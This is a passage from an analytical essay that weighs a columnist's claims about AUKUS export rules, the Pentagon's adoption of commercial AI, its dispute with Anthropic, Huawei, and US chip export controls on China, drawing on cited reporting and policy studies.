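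The evidence therefore supports Kampmark's claims about American power better than his claims about Australian losses. Washington still controls re-exports of its technology and decides what the American exemption excludes. But the reform did not give it control over technology that Australians develop on their own, and some Australian companies now trade with less paperwork.

The law behind the AUKUS exemption also lets the president suspend it to protect vital American security or foreign policy interests. The State Department suspended Canada's long-standing exemption in 1999 after missile technology had leaked through the country to Iran and China, and restored part of it in 2001 once Ottawa had agreed to bring its controls closer to American ones. Greenwalt and Corben think a suspension of the AUKUS exemption is unlikely, given how much all three governments have invested. But a suspension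 would do more harm the more the scheme succeeded, because companies that had built their business around licence-free trade would have the most to lose.

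## The AI race with China, chip controls and the Pentagon

In *Perilous Surrender*, Kampmark (2026) accuses the Pentagon of having fallen for artificial intelligence "at virtually every level of its operations". His main evidence in this October column is GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models. The Pentagon announced the portal in December 2025 and intends it for more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. Kampmark calls the launch the start of "full-throated cognitive surrender". The portal started with Google's Gemini and now also offers Grok and a military version of ChatGPT.

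The portal shows that the Pentagon is buying a lot of AI, but not that it lets AI make its decisions. Much of what Kampmark describes is office software, such as ChatGPT Mil, which keeps a long project's files together and searches them. To prove surrender, he would have to show that staff accept the models' output without checking it. Two of his quotations suggest some caution. Under the Pentagon's contracts, AI companies are to help forecast the risks of future models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Guidance from August 2026 on AI-assisted software keeps people "fully accountable" for its security, and Kampmark gives the Pentagon some credit for that.

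The use of AI in combat is better evidence for Kampmark. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, in Operation Epic Fury. It accessed the model through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir. Officers have less time to check a model's output during a war, and their mistakes can kill people.

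Kampmark's column discusses rivalry with other powers by quoting a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth told the armed forces to build on their "lead over our adversaries" and become an "AI-first" force "from front to back". Kampmark responds with a joke ("Why not sideways, above and below?"), so it is unclear whether he thinks the rivalry is a real reason for the hurry or a pretext. The difference matters because a close rival could justify some haste that would otherwise be reckless.

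### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and in early 2026 Claude was the only leading AI model known to be running on the department's classified networks, according to Wildeford in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", or force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the department had never used against an American company. Quartz (2026) notes that Congress wrote the two laws behind the label to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

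Kampmark correctly describes Anthropic's two restrictions and the Pentagon's response. But he writes as if the label simply led to the removal of the company's products from "all national security assets and systems". Rosen (2026) records that Hegseth announced a six-month transition, amid reports that the military was relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran. The six months had run out by October, so the products may have been removed by then. Even so, the Pentagon had kept using Claude in wartime after calling its maker a risk to national security.

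His remark that Anthropic's legal challenges have had "mixed results" is accurate. Legal experts quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) had expected the label to fail in court. In August a federal court in California rejected one version of it, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

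Kampmark dismisses the affair as a "hiccup", but it complicates his thesis. A department that had surrendered to AI would probably not have fought with the maker of a model it was using in a war. The Pentagon insisted that it, not a supplier, should decide how to use AI. That objection has some force and resembles Kampmark's own complaint that Australia depends on American suppliers who can attach conditions. Wildeford grants the Pentagon "a legitimate principle" but calls its strategy for enforcing it "terrible". Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. By branding the company a security risk, he also warned every other supplier against setting its own limits.

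### Huawei

Kampmark dealt with China directly in an earlier column for Scoop, in February 2020. He described a conflict that was moving from trade to technology, and mocked American efforts to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, out of European 5G networks. He called the Australian officials who supported those efforts "loyal, unflinching deputies".

Kampmark's own facts don't fit that description well. Australia excluded Huawei in 2018 and then sent officials to London and New Delhi to make the case. Two years later, Washington was still struggling to persuade Europe. Australia seems to have acted more on its own assessment, even if the result pleased the Americans. Kampmark also quotes the Australian intelligence official Simeon Gilding, who feared that Chinese spies could use Huawei's access to British networks "to insert bad code". He mocks Gilding's tone but never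 says whether the fear was justified.

Kampmark judged that the Americans had gained little on Huawei at that month's Munich Security Conference. Five months later Britain, which Washington had lectured without success, reversed its position and banned new Huawei 5G equipment, largely because new American export rules had made the company's chip supply unreliable.

### How the chip controls developed

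Searches found no column by Kampmark on the chip controls, Nvidia or DeepSeek. This section still covers the controls because they are Washington's most direct attempt to slow Chinese AI.

For nearly 30 years American policy was to keep China one or two generations behind, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping Away at Global Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Washington restricted each new technology and released older ones. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The export rule that followed in October covered people as well as products, so Americans needed a licence to help develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, Washington could expect the rule to hurt China because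 all high-end chips had some American connection and China had no substitutes of equal quality. Because the chips are dual-use, a rule with a military purpose inevitably restricted civilian AI too.

The rule limited the performance of chips sold to China, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slower versions that complied. The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. This deal made the policy harder to defend on security grounds, because a share of the revenue would not make a dangerous chip safer, and there had been little reason to block the chip if it was harmless.

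By then Chinese companies also had a way round the controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology giants. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets this business and also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

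Officials in Washington were divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of saying in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end".

The rule also favours American companies abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries does not apply to qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Malaysian one to expand in Malaysia. As with ITAR, a country that depends on American technology has to accept American decisions about who may use it.

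### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls doubt that anyone can restrict a chip to civilian use once it is in China. "Once exports reach China, the Communist Party can direct their use," Charles Parton says in RUSI's *Trump’s Nvidia U-turn*. On this view, the controls can be useful without stopping Chinese AI altogether. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, and the armed forces have to compete with them for supplies. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the restrictions have limited China's access to the equipment it needs to make next-generation chips.

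The same assessment contains the best argument against the controls. China is investing more in its own advanced chips, and American firms are losing market share and therefore some of the revenue that pays for their research. The controls may give the United States a few years' advantage but strengthen its future competitors. They also haven't kept Chinese companies from building strong models. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o in early 2025, at a small fraction of the price.

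DeepSeek's results left the United States far short of "as large a lead as possible", but they don't show that the controls failed. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and China might have been ahead. Chinese companies were still using Nvidia's chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Their success with rented American chips is evidence that they could get around the controls, but weak evidence of how they would have managed without the chips.

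Comparing the best models is a poor way to judge access to chips. An army or an economy that wants to use AI everywhere needs to run many copies of a good model, and the comparison only measures how good the model is. Enforcing the remote-access rule for a year or two would be a better test. If Chinese companies keep pace without the rented chips, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

### Calling it an arms race

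Hegseth treats AI as an arms race that one side must win when he talks of "dominance". A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warns that such language can be self-fulfilling. If each government cites the other's haste as a reason to hurry, both will find it harder to slow down or cooperate. One contributor, the war historian Lawrence Freedman, shows that domestic pressures can drive these competitions as much as real strategic need. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, come closer to calling the race a pretext, describing AI as partly a public relations tool for getting more money out of taxpayers.

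Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks the danger is real whatever people call it. In a statement published by the US Senate, she warns that China could develop a military able to act faster than the United States can. She wants the Pentagon to "accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Verity Harding, another contributor to the Cambridge collection, accepts that competition over AI is inevitable but objects to the arms-race language. Flournoy wants speed but also wants the AI to be "responsible". They could probably agree that a real rivalry doesn't justify every measure taken in its name. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a good example, since even someone who cared only about beating China would hesitate to drive out the supplier of a model that American forces were using in a war.

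Harding also warns that talk of an arms race sidelines middle powers such as Britain. The warning applies at least as well to Australia, and it would support Kampmark's argument better than a joke about Hegseth's prose.
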